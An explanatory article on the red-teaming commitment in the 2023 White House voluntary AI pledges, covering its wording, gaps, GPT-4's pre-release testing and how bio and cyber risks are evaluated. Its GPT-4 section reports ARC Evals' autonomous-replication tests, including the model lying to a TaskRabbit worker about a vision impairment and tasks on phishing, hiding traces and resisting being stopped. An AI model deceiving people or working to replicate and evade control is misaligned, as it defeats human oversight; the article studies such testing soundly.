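# The internal and external red-teaming pledge in the 2023 White House AI commitments

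## The July 2023 commitments and what red-teaming means

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. In the first ("the pledge"), the companies promised that both their own staff and independent experts would red-team major new models. Red-teaming means probing a model or system, as an adversary or a domain expert would, to find harmful capabilities and failures.

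The White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had signed, bringing the total to 16.

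In the other commitments, the companies agreed to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also agreed to research harms such as bias, apply AI to problems like climate change and cancer, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They promised to describe their red-teaming in these reports.

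The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (the July text) contains the full wording for the first seven companies. The eight companies that signed in September agreed to a slightly different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (the September text). Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text limits it to generative models more powerful overall than any released by then, and names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the baseline. The September text limits it to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company has already produced.

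The fact sheets contain no such limit and refer only to testing AI systems before release. Within days, Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Noteworthy* that the July commitments, unlike the fact sheets, leave out any new model that merely equals GPT-4, and apparently narrow-purpose systems as well. The September wording covers some weaker models, because a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 would still be committed to red-teaming its next, stronger one.

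The commitments are voluntary, and White House officials told CNN that they had no mechanism to enforce them. The companies said only that they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using it by the 1960s for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour in an exercise, while a blue team represented the United States. Some red teams tried to infiltrate their own side's front lines. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teams with the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, whose job was to find flaws in a candidate's case for sainthood.

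Computer security adopted the idea early. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an operating system that preceded Unix. His 1972 report set out a method for breaking into such systems that The CyberWire, a trade publication, regards as still the basis of penetration testing. Penetration testers look for any flaw they can find, whereas a red team works out what a particular adversary would attack. WTOP (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. The exercise also tests the defenders' response.

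Researchers proposed red-teaming AI several years before the pledge. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described it as especially suitable for AI-enabled hacking and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to make a model fail. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that every organisation developing AI run red-team exercises and share its methods, and warned that existing approaches were insufficient for AI.

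A security red team tries to get into a network, whereas someone red-teaming a language model often has ordinary access already and tries to provoke answers that the developer does not want the model to give. If a chemist asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, the answer may reveal a danger that a security engineer would miss. This is why developers recruit specialists in biology or disinformation alongside hackers. Some exercises also invite members of the public to probe a system under controlled conditions, which *Reality Check* (2025) presents as a complement to expert testing.

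Three other kinds of scrutiny overlap with red-teaming and are easy to confuse with it. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, usually with fixed tasks and a score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's results as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Such scores can be used to compare models, but only on the tasks in the set. Red-teamers have no fixed set of tasks and adapt their attacks to what they find.

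An audit compares an organisation's conduct with a stated requirement. The July text includes a promise to restrict access to unreleased weights to people whose job requires it, and an auditor could check this by comparing the list of people with access against their duties, without prompting the model. A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment to outsiders who report a flaw. The fourth White House commitment calls for bounties, contests or prizes because weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming. A user who finds a way around a released model's refusals and reports it for a reward is taking part in a bounty programme, whereas a specialist whom the company invites to look for the same weakness before release is an external red-teamer.

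In practice, the boundaries of red-teaming are loose. The White House treated it as one form of "model safety and capability evaluations", and neither the July nor the September text defines it. Two years later, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) still found that AI red-teaming lacked a coherent theoretical foundation. A company could therefore apply the word to anything from a few days of improvised prompting to months of work by weapons specialists, so the name alone is poor evidence of how thoroughly anyone has tested a model.

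### GPT-4 before the pledge

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement. It also published a system card, the report that a developer releases with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, as an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card describes external red-teaming by more than 50 experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, the month the model finished training. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law and healthcare.

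The experts worked with early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and with versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI first tested the areas where it guessed the risks were greatest, then adjusted and ran further rounds as it added protections. Its staff also adversarially tested the launch version on 10 March 2023. OpenAI built automated evaluations to measure how likely the model was to produce hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice in response to prompts designed to elicit them. The experts' findings helped OpenAI decide which of these evaluations to build.

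On weapons, red-teamers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. This is an early, rough measurement of uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. OpenAI did not report the number of questions or the average time saved, so the comparison gives little idea of how much faster GPT-4 was overall. The testers also found that many answers were too vague or impractical to use and that long answers were more likely to contain errors. None of them could get the model to engineer a new biochemical substance. In cybersecurity, outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but performed poorly at building working attacks on them.

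One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a chemical supplier's catalogue and a program for planning syntheses. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find alternative compounds available to buy. The tester then tried to order one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. Testing only the model's text would not have revealed any of this.

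In the best-known part of the exercise, ARC Evals examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without human direction. ARC Evals was then a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is now the independent organisation METR. The team wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. Individual tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current server.

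ARC Evals found that the versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. The finding has two large gaps, both of which OpenAI acknowledged. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better problem-solving, both relevant to what had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final model, with fine-tuning by ARC Evals, but it released the model without those tests. The negative result therefore did not settle whether the released model carried this serious risk.

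In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the solution. ARC Evals' later account, *The TaskRabbit example*, explains that at this stage the team let humans help the agent when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because the team wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have carried out such a plan alone.

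ARC Evals had also examined Anthropic's Claude, and reported on both evaluations on 17 March 2023 in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023). Later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) set out a more developed method. In its summary, *ARC Evals new report*, the team judged it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring those versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to autonomous replication. It added that results depended heavily on the prompts and on the software around the model. A failed attempt may therefore reflect the testers' set-up as much as the model.

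OpenAI acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many had advanced degrees or industry experience, which probably influenced the risks they looked for and how they interpreted them. The company called the exercise very useful but not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. It also admitted in a footnote that it used "red teaming" more loosely than security specialists do, and said it was working towards clearer terms, in part to avoid false assurances.

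### What officials expected the pledge to add

Outside testing predated the pledge. CNN reported that most of the seven companies already did internal red-teaming, and that the new element was a commitment by all of them, for the first time, to let outside experts test their systems before release. OpenAI had already done this once and was promising to continue. The pledge could change more at any company that had until then relied on its own staff. Tim Fist, in the think tank's commentary, estimated that the first seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems.

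The July text gives three reasons for robust red-teaming: building successful products, sustaining public confidence, and guarding against significant national security threats. President Biden emphasized responsibility. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes him on the companies' "fundamental obligation" to ensure that their products are safe.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy at the White House, told CNN that external red-teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". CNN took this to mean that a government regulator or licensing body might one day run the outside tests itself. Reed said the technology industry had made a mistake by warding off oversight a decade earlier, and he wanted a sturdy "bridge to regulation". The July text calls the commitments only a first step towards binding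 obligations. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the White House later described it as building on the commitments of the first 15 signatories.

Others doubted that companies would keep such promises in the meantime. James Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, told CNN that in the history of social media, many companies had offered "a lot of lip service" and then put profit first. Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met them, since a company can meet a commitment on paper without doing the work well enough to reduce the risk.

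## What the text promises and what it leaves open

The pledge is fewer than 300 words long, so the least a company could do to meet it on paper depends on how one reads a few phrases. In the White House's July text, it has a one-sentence heading, a paragraph of explanation, a list of five risk areas and a closing paragraph on research and disclosure. Some sentences only record the signatories' beliefs and impose no specific duty, such as the one saying that companies "understand" that robust red-teaming is essential. The duties are in the sentences where companies "commit" to something or "will ensure" it.

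### The pledge clause by clause

In the heading, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. A model is the trained network, whereas a system also includes the software around it, such as filters and search tools. The word "or" lets a company choose which to test, and the choice can change the result, because a filter may block a dangerous answer that the model alone would give. The text mentions internal red-teaming only in the heading. The sentences after it cover the wider red-teaming regime and its outside contributors.

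The pledge calls for a red-teaming regime that is "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed". The word "regime" suggests ongoing testing rather than a single exercise, and the adjectives suggest several kinds of test, run by people with relevant expertise who record what they did. The pledge doesn't specify how to measure any of these qualities. WilmerHale noted that the companies had not agreed to a common series of tests or benchmarks, so two companies could both comply while running tests that can't be compared. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public documents of all 16 signatories. They found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to write their own.

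In developing the regime, companies commit to "drawing on independent domain experts", which does not clearly require those experts to test the model themselves. A biologist could contribute expertise by writing questions for the company's staff to put to the model, without ever using the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, recognises a similar kind of outside work that it calls confirmatory assessment, in which outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions hold up. Such a review can be valuable, but it need not involve attacking the model. The heading's "external red-teaming" suggests hands-on testing, and a company that had only consulted outsiders would have trouble reconciling that with the heading, though it could still cite the paragraph underneath, where consultation appears to be enough.

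The regime must cover "all major public releases of new models within scope". "Within scope" limits the pledge to more powerful models, which Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered a notable feature of the announcement. Within that limit, "all" is firm, but the words around it can be read broadly or narrowly. An update to an existing model may or may not count as new, and a preview for a few hundred business customers may or may not count as public. Commitment 6, on public reports, covers "significant" releases instead of "major" ones, and neither the July nor the September text explains whether the two words mean the same thing.

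The clause covers public releases, so it does not apply to models still in training or models used only by the company's own staff. A developer could use a new model internally for months, and give it access to code and company networks, before the pledge required red-teaming. The third commitment does cover unreleased models, but it only protects their weights against theft and leaks. Companies' later safety policies go further, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes evaluation timetables that can extend to the training period.

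The clause commits companies to advancing research on model evaluations, and at the end it adds AI safety research, including interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and robustness against misuse. Pairing this research with red-teaming makes sense, because finding a failure seldom explains what caused it or how to prevent it. But the clause sets no budget or deadline and doesn't require companies to publish the research, so almost any developer with a safety team could claim to be keeping this part of the pledge.

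Companies commit to publicly disclosing their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in transparency reports. That phrase covers how a company tests, including whom it brings in, when, and by what methods, but not what the testers found.

### Testing "before" release and publishing "results"

The public heard a stronger promise than the written pledge makes. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the president said companies must make sure their technology is safe before releasing it, which meant testing it and making the results public. He called the commitments "real" and "concrete". The White House also put a preamble on safety, security and trust before the numbered commitments in the July text, and summarised the commitments in a fact sheet. These accounts differ on the points that matter most to red-teaming.

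| Part of the July announcement | Testing before release | Outside testers | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's remarks | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Preamble to the July text | Yes | Yes, "external testing" | Yes |
| July fact sheet | Yes | Yes, for part of the testing | No mention |
| The pledge (commitment 1) | No mention | Yes, "independent domain experts" | No, only procedures |
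| Commitment 6, on public reports | Implied | No mention | Yes, but only as something reports "should include" |

Outside commentators tended to repeat the firmer versions. The Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described the commitments as meant to ensure that products are safe before companies release them. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, listed the first commitment as "pre-deployment AI security testing". Both are fair summaries of the fact sheet, but the pledge itself does not require testing to happen before release.

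The natural reading of the pledge is that companies will red-team their models before releasing them. The preamble to the same document supports this reading, and a regime "for" public releases makes little sense if the work starts afterwards. Commitment 6 also refers to testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment", which a developer would normally settle before deploying it. A company that red-teamed a model only after release could still argue, though weakly, that it had kept the pledge, because the White House introduced only the numbered list as the commitments the companies were making.

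The difference over results is harder to resolve. Under commitment 6, companies commit to publishing a report for each significant release within scope, which should include the results of any adversarial testing they used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. If adversarial testing means roughly the same as red-teaming, the pledge covers how the company tested and commitment 6 covers what the tests found, so together they come close to matching the preamble.

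The reporting commitment has two gaps. Companies "commit" to publishing a report, but the report only "should" include the test results, so a company that omits them can say it published what it promised. The provision on results also covers only tests that the company ran to decide whether the model was fit to deploy. It would not cover an exercise that the company classed as research or ran after release.

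Commitment 6 also has an exception for safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities, which companies need to disclose only as far as is responsible. As worded, the exception does not cover the results of adversarial testing, but companies would have good reason to apply it there too, because a list of prompts that had produced usable instructions for a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to make one. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. WilmerHale added that the companies had not agreed how often to publish reports or how detailed to make them. The firm is only partly right about frequency, since a report is due with each significant release, but it is right about detail.

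### What changed in September

The White House's September text, which the next eight companies agreed to, has no preamble and therefore lacks the passage about testing products before their introduction and publishing the results. The accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), nevertheless repeats the two sentences on testing from the July fact sheet word for word. Anyone comparing only the fact sheets would conclude that both groups had made the same promise about red-teaming.

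Apart from the new scope clause, four changes bear on the pledge. First, the commitments now concern "generative AI (foundation) model technology" instead of AI technology in general. A foundation model is a large model that other products build on. This change makes little difference to red-teaming, because the July scope clause already referred to generative models.

The White House also added a sentence to the introduction recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their role, and that companies should manage risk according to what each system can do. This suited the second group, which included a chipmaker and several business-software companies. But the September text does not assign specific duties to any role, which leaves each company to work out its own share. Wang and colleagues criticised the commitments for treating all 16 signatories almost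 identically and recommended tailoring them to each company or to its place in the supply chain.

In the pledge, companies now understand robust red-teaming to be essential "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The phrase is oddly placed, because it qualifies the companies' belief in red-teaming and not their duty to do it. It presumably means that red-teaming should not break the law or a contract. Unlike privacy law, contracts are partly under a company's control. A company that builds on another developer's model may have accepted terms that restrict testing, and it may have signed confidentiality agreements with its testers. The same phrase appears in the commitment on sharing information.

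The most important change concerns the list of risks. The July signatories must give significant attention to all five areas, whereas the September signatories must do so "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is reasonable for an image generator, which does not need to be tested for the ability to copy itself to another server. For a general-purpose model the qualifier is circular, because a company often cannot know what a model is capable of until someone has tested it. A developer that skips the test for cyberattacks because it assumes its model cannot help with them may have missed the capability.

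The difference also affects later judgements of these companies. When Wang and colleagues scored how well each signatory's red-teaming covered the listed risks, they quoted the July wording as their standard, without the qualifier. A September signatory with a narrow product could fairly object that it had promised less.

The remaining sentences of the pledge, including the promise to disclose procedures, did not change between July and September. Nor did commitment 6.

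### Decisions left to the companies

The table below sets out the main gaps. Except where it refers to the July preamble, it applies to both texts.

| Question | Relevant wording | What a company can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers:** who counts as independent? | "independent domain experts", with no definition | Whether to accept paid consultants, business partners or former staff |
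| **Testers:** who chooses them? | None | Whether to pick them itself or let an outside body do so |
| **Testers:** who pays? | None | Whether to pay, and how much |
| **Depth:** how many hours? | "detailed"; "significant attention" | Any length of time |
| **Depth:** what access? | None | Anything from an ordinary chat window to further training of the model |
| **Depth:** safeguards on or off? | "models or systems" | Whether testers meet the model with its filters and refusals in place |
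| **Depth:** which version? | "new models" | Whether testers see the final version or an earlier one |
| **Consequences:** what does a bad finding oblige? | None in the pledge; the July preamble refers to a duty to make products safe | Whether to fix the fault, delay, test again or release anyway |
| **Publication:** whose right is it? | Companies disclose their procedures | Whether testers may publish their own findings |
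| **Publication:** how much? | "procedures"; results that reports "should include" | Length and level of detail |
| **Timing:** training and internal use | "public releases" | Whether to red-team at all before preparing a release |

On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller wrote that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology. On any ordinary reading, the word "independent" rules out current employees, but it does not clearly rule out a consultant who gets most of her income from the company or an academic who needs its computers for his research. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that academics' reliance on company partnerships for computing power affects which questions they ask. Payment alone does not settle whether a tester is independent, since financial auditors also take fees from the firms they audit.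 But if a company picks and pays its testers and can decline to invite them back, they have some reason to avoid causing trouble, and the pledge contains nothing to offset this.

How deeply testers can examine a model affects how much a negative result shows. ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune them, so it could not determine what the released model could do. Under the pledge, a company could repeat that arrangement with every later model. Testing with safeguards on shows how well they hold against the attacks testers try, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. A report is nearly impossible to interpret if it doesn't say which kind of testing took place.

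Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes one developer's account of its outside testing, which illustrates how such choices arise in practice. The number of requests that testers could send to the model depended on the partner and the type of evaluation. The developer did not log or keep the testers' prompts, which protected their methods, though testers shared prompts and answers where both sides had agreed to it. The testers chose their own approach, from open-ended probing to automated tests, and worked for varying amounts of time. They had considerable freedom in some respects, but the developer's own experts had the final say on how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. The pledge sets no minimum for how much freedom a developer must give outside testers.

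The pledge does not say what a company must do about a bad finding. If an outside chemist shows that a model gives real help with a nerve agent, her test fulfils the company's duty to red-team, and the pledge does not require the company to fix the model or even reply to her. Releasing the model unchanged would conflict with the July preamble, which requires companies to make sure products are safe before introducing them. But the White House set no standard of safety, and the fourth commitment acknowledges that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, so some findings must be compatible with release. METR lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of companies' later policies, which suggests that companies could have agreed on some such conditions in principle.

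This gap is made worse by another, which is that only the company promises to publish anything. If the chemist has signed a confidentiality agreement, she may be unable to tell anyone that the company ignored her, and the public would have only the company's description of its procedures.

### Two consultants for three days

The pledge's wording could cover very limited testing. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot powerful enough to fall within either scope clause. It hires a microbiologist and a computer-security specialist for three days each. They use the ordinary chat window with the safeguards on, while a few employees try to break the same version. The company then releases the chatbot with a report. In its only paragraph on testing, the company states that outside experts in biology and cybersecurity red-teamed the model alongside its staff before release, using manual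 prompts.

The company has done both internal and external red-teaming, as the heading requires. It used more than one independent expert, and their fields match two of the listed risks. It disclosed a procedure in one paragraph, which is enough because the pledge sets no minimum length. The company also kept the fact sheet's promise of testing before release, done partly by independent experts.

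Whether a company has the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime it pledged can be open to dispute. A company that spent three days prompting a model before one release could say that it covered more than one field, used specialists and kept notes. A critic could reply that one such exercise is too little to count as a regime. The critic has the better reading of "regime", but could not say how much testing would be enough.

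The company has more trouble meeting the duty to give "significant attention" to the five risk areas. The two consultants worked six days between them, or just over one day per area, and neither is an expert on bias or self-replication. Under the July text this looks like a breach, unless the employees made up the difference. Under the September text, the company can declare self-replication and the control of physical systems irrelevant to a chatbot. That leaves two days for each of the other three areas, which makes the case for a breach much weaker.

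Hiring the consultants does not help the company meet its research duty. The company also falls short of commitment 6, because its paragraph describes methods but gives no results. Wang and colleagues likewise gave Amazon no point for reporting adversarial testing, because it had described human, automated, internal and external red-teaming without giving results. The invented company could still reply that reports only "should" include results.

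Suppose finally that on the third afternoon the microbiologist gets the chatbot to correct a serious mistake in a plan for growing a dangerous bacterium. The company thanks her and releases the model on schedule. It has acted against the preamble, at least in spirit, but it still meets every clause of the numbered pledge that it met that morning. OpenAI's work with more than 50 experts on GPT-4 would satisfy many of the same phrases, so they cover a wide range of effort.

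### The argument over loose wording

The White House had good reason to leave some of this open. The pledge describes safety and capability evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry" in which more work remains. If officials had prescribed a set of tests in July 2023, companies might have kept running them after better ones appeared, and treated a pass as proof of safety. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, likewise considers the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe, although it regards such evaluations as critical for encouraging companies to improve.

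Flexibility also helps companies direct effort to where the danger is. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, depending on the model, its use, the assessors' qualifications and the risk. A fixed minimum of 200 hours, for example, could waste specialists' time on a harmless model and be far too little for a dangerous one. The Forum represents the developers who would have to meet any such minimum, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound, if incomplete. Wang and colleagues criticize the wording but grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. A stricter text might also have attracted fewer than 16 signatures, though this is a guess.

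They object that the White House could have kept this flexibility and still told companies what it wanted. They call the wording "often vague" and ask how much internal or external red-teaming it was meant to produce. They recommend stating a specific goal for each commitment and the evidence that would show a company had met it, with the details in an appendix if needed to keep the main document readable. Without this, a company can announce that it has kept a promise based only on its own judgement, which may give the impression of action when nothing has changed.

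Two of the researchers independently judged whether each company had met each of 30 indicators drawn from the commitments. They agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 75.6%. With yes-or-no scores split about evenly, two people guessing at random would agree roughly half the time. The researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, but differences in how much detail companies' documents gave also contributed. The agreement figure covers all eight commitments, and the red-teaming pledge is more specific than commitment 7, a general promise to advance privacy and protect children that the researchers found the clearest case of vagueness.

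The pledge does not say whether external red-teaming must be an organised initiative dedicated to the purpose, so Wang and colleagues had to set their own threshold. Adobe works with outside security researchers, including through a bug bounty, but they gave it no credit for external red-teaming because they did not regard this work as such an initiative. Their threshold is sensible, but Adobe could have chosen a different one that was also consistent with the pledge's wording.

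Scientific uncertainty justifies only some of the gaps in the wording. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would best reveal whether a model could help make a weapon, and few would claim to know how many hours of testing are enough. But officials could have decided without further research whether testers may publish, and whether a company must tell them which version they are testing. They could also have left the number of hours open and still asked companies to report it, along with the access they gave testers and the state of the safeguards. Companies would still have been free to experiment, and outsiders could have compared the results, which would also have helped the research that the pledge is meant to advance.

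The list of risks is the most precise part of the pledge, which makes it possible to check a company's testing against it. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. The July text names self-replication and the effects of tool use, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon had tested for either. They could not similarly check the hours Amazon's testers worked or the access they had, because Amazon had promised nothing about them.

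## The risk areas the text names and how each is tested

The pledge's five areas involve different routes to harm, so each needs its own kind of test. If a model helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen, that person still has to do the laboratory work, so the best test compares people who have the model with people who don't. A self-replicating model would need no human help, so researchers give the model a computer and a goal and see how far it gets toward that goal.

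Companies pledged to give these areas "significant attention" when planning their tests, but the White House set no threshold, such as a success rate above which a company must strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI has since set its own thresholds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level and strengthened its protections before releasing the model in September 2026.

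### Biological, chemical and radiological weapons

The concern is that models may "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. For biological weapons, much of the barrier is expertise. Making a virus takes someone who can choose the right genetic material, plan many steps, handle living cells and work out why an experiment failed. The fear is that a model could give a malicious amateur the guidance a trained colleague would provide. Chemical weapons raise the same concern. In expert comments that the think tank CNAS (2023) published three days after the July announcement, Caleb Withers pointed to research in which a system running on GPT-4 could plan and carry out experiments, some of which involved synthesizing chemical weapons.

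The cheapest tests are sets of questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes one set on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models in 2025 beat the biologists' score by about 60%. UK AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory instructions, marks these out of ten for feasibility, and has tried some of them in a laboratory. These scores measure what a model knows, but not whether an amateur could extract that knowledge and use it.

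Uplift studies address this by comparing people who have access to models with people who don't. In one UK AISI study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them.

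*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of 153 people who, unlike those above, had to do laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and a firewall blocked AI tools.

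Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

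The preregistered main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore found no significant uplift, but their result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. They had planned the trial expecting 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

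Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

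Several factors may explain why the gain was fourfold at a computer but small in the laboratory. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice cannot easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can. Poor prompting may also have contributed, although participants who used models more did no better at cell culture. UK AISI, however, reports that in its own unpublished studies, novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed.

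The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But participants had GPT-5 only for the last weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that high scores on biology questions overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory in mid-2025, but weak evidence about a trained biologist or a 2026 model.

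The list includes radiological risks but not nuclear ones. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb, whereas a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms. Read literally, the pledge requires significant attention to whether a model helps with a dirty bomb, but not to whether it helps design a nuclear warhead. The White House gave no reason in either text. It may have thought that the heading's reference to national security concerns covered nuclear weapons, or that private groups couldn't build them without enriched uranium or plutonium, even with a model's help. OpenAI had already recruited nuclear specialists to test GPT-4, so the omission was not because such testing was impractical.

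### Cyber capabilities

The list includes three ways a model could help an attacker: discovering a vulnerability, exploiting it, and "operational use", which presumably means running the attack itself. The White House added that such capabilities could also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", an allowance it made for no other area. A high score is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold a model, and much depends on who can use the capability.

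Simple cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may require dozens of steps across many machines.

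UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

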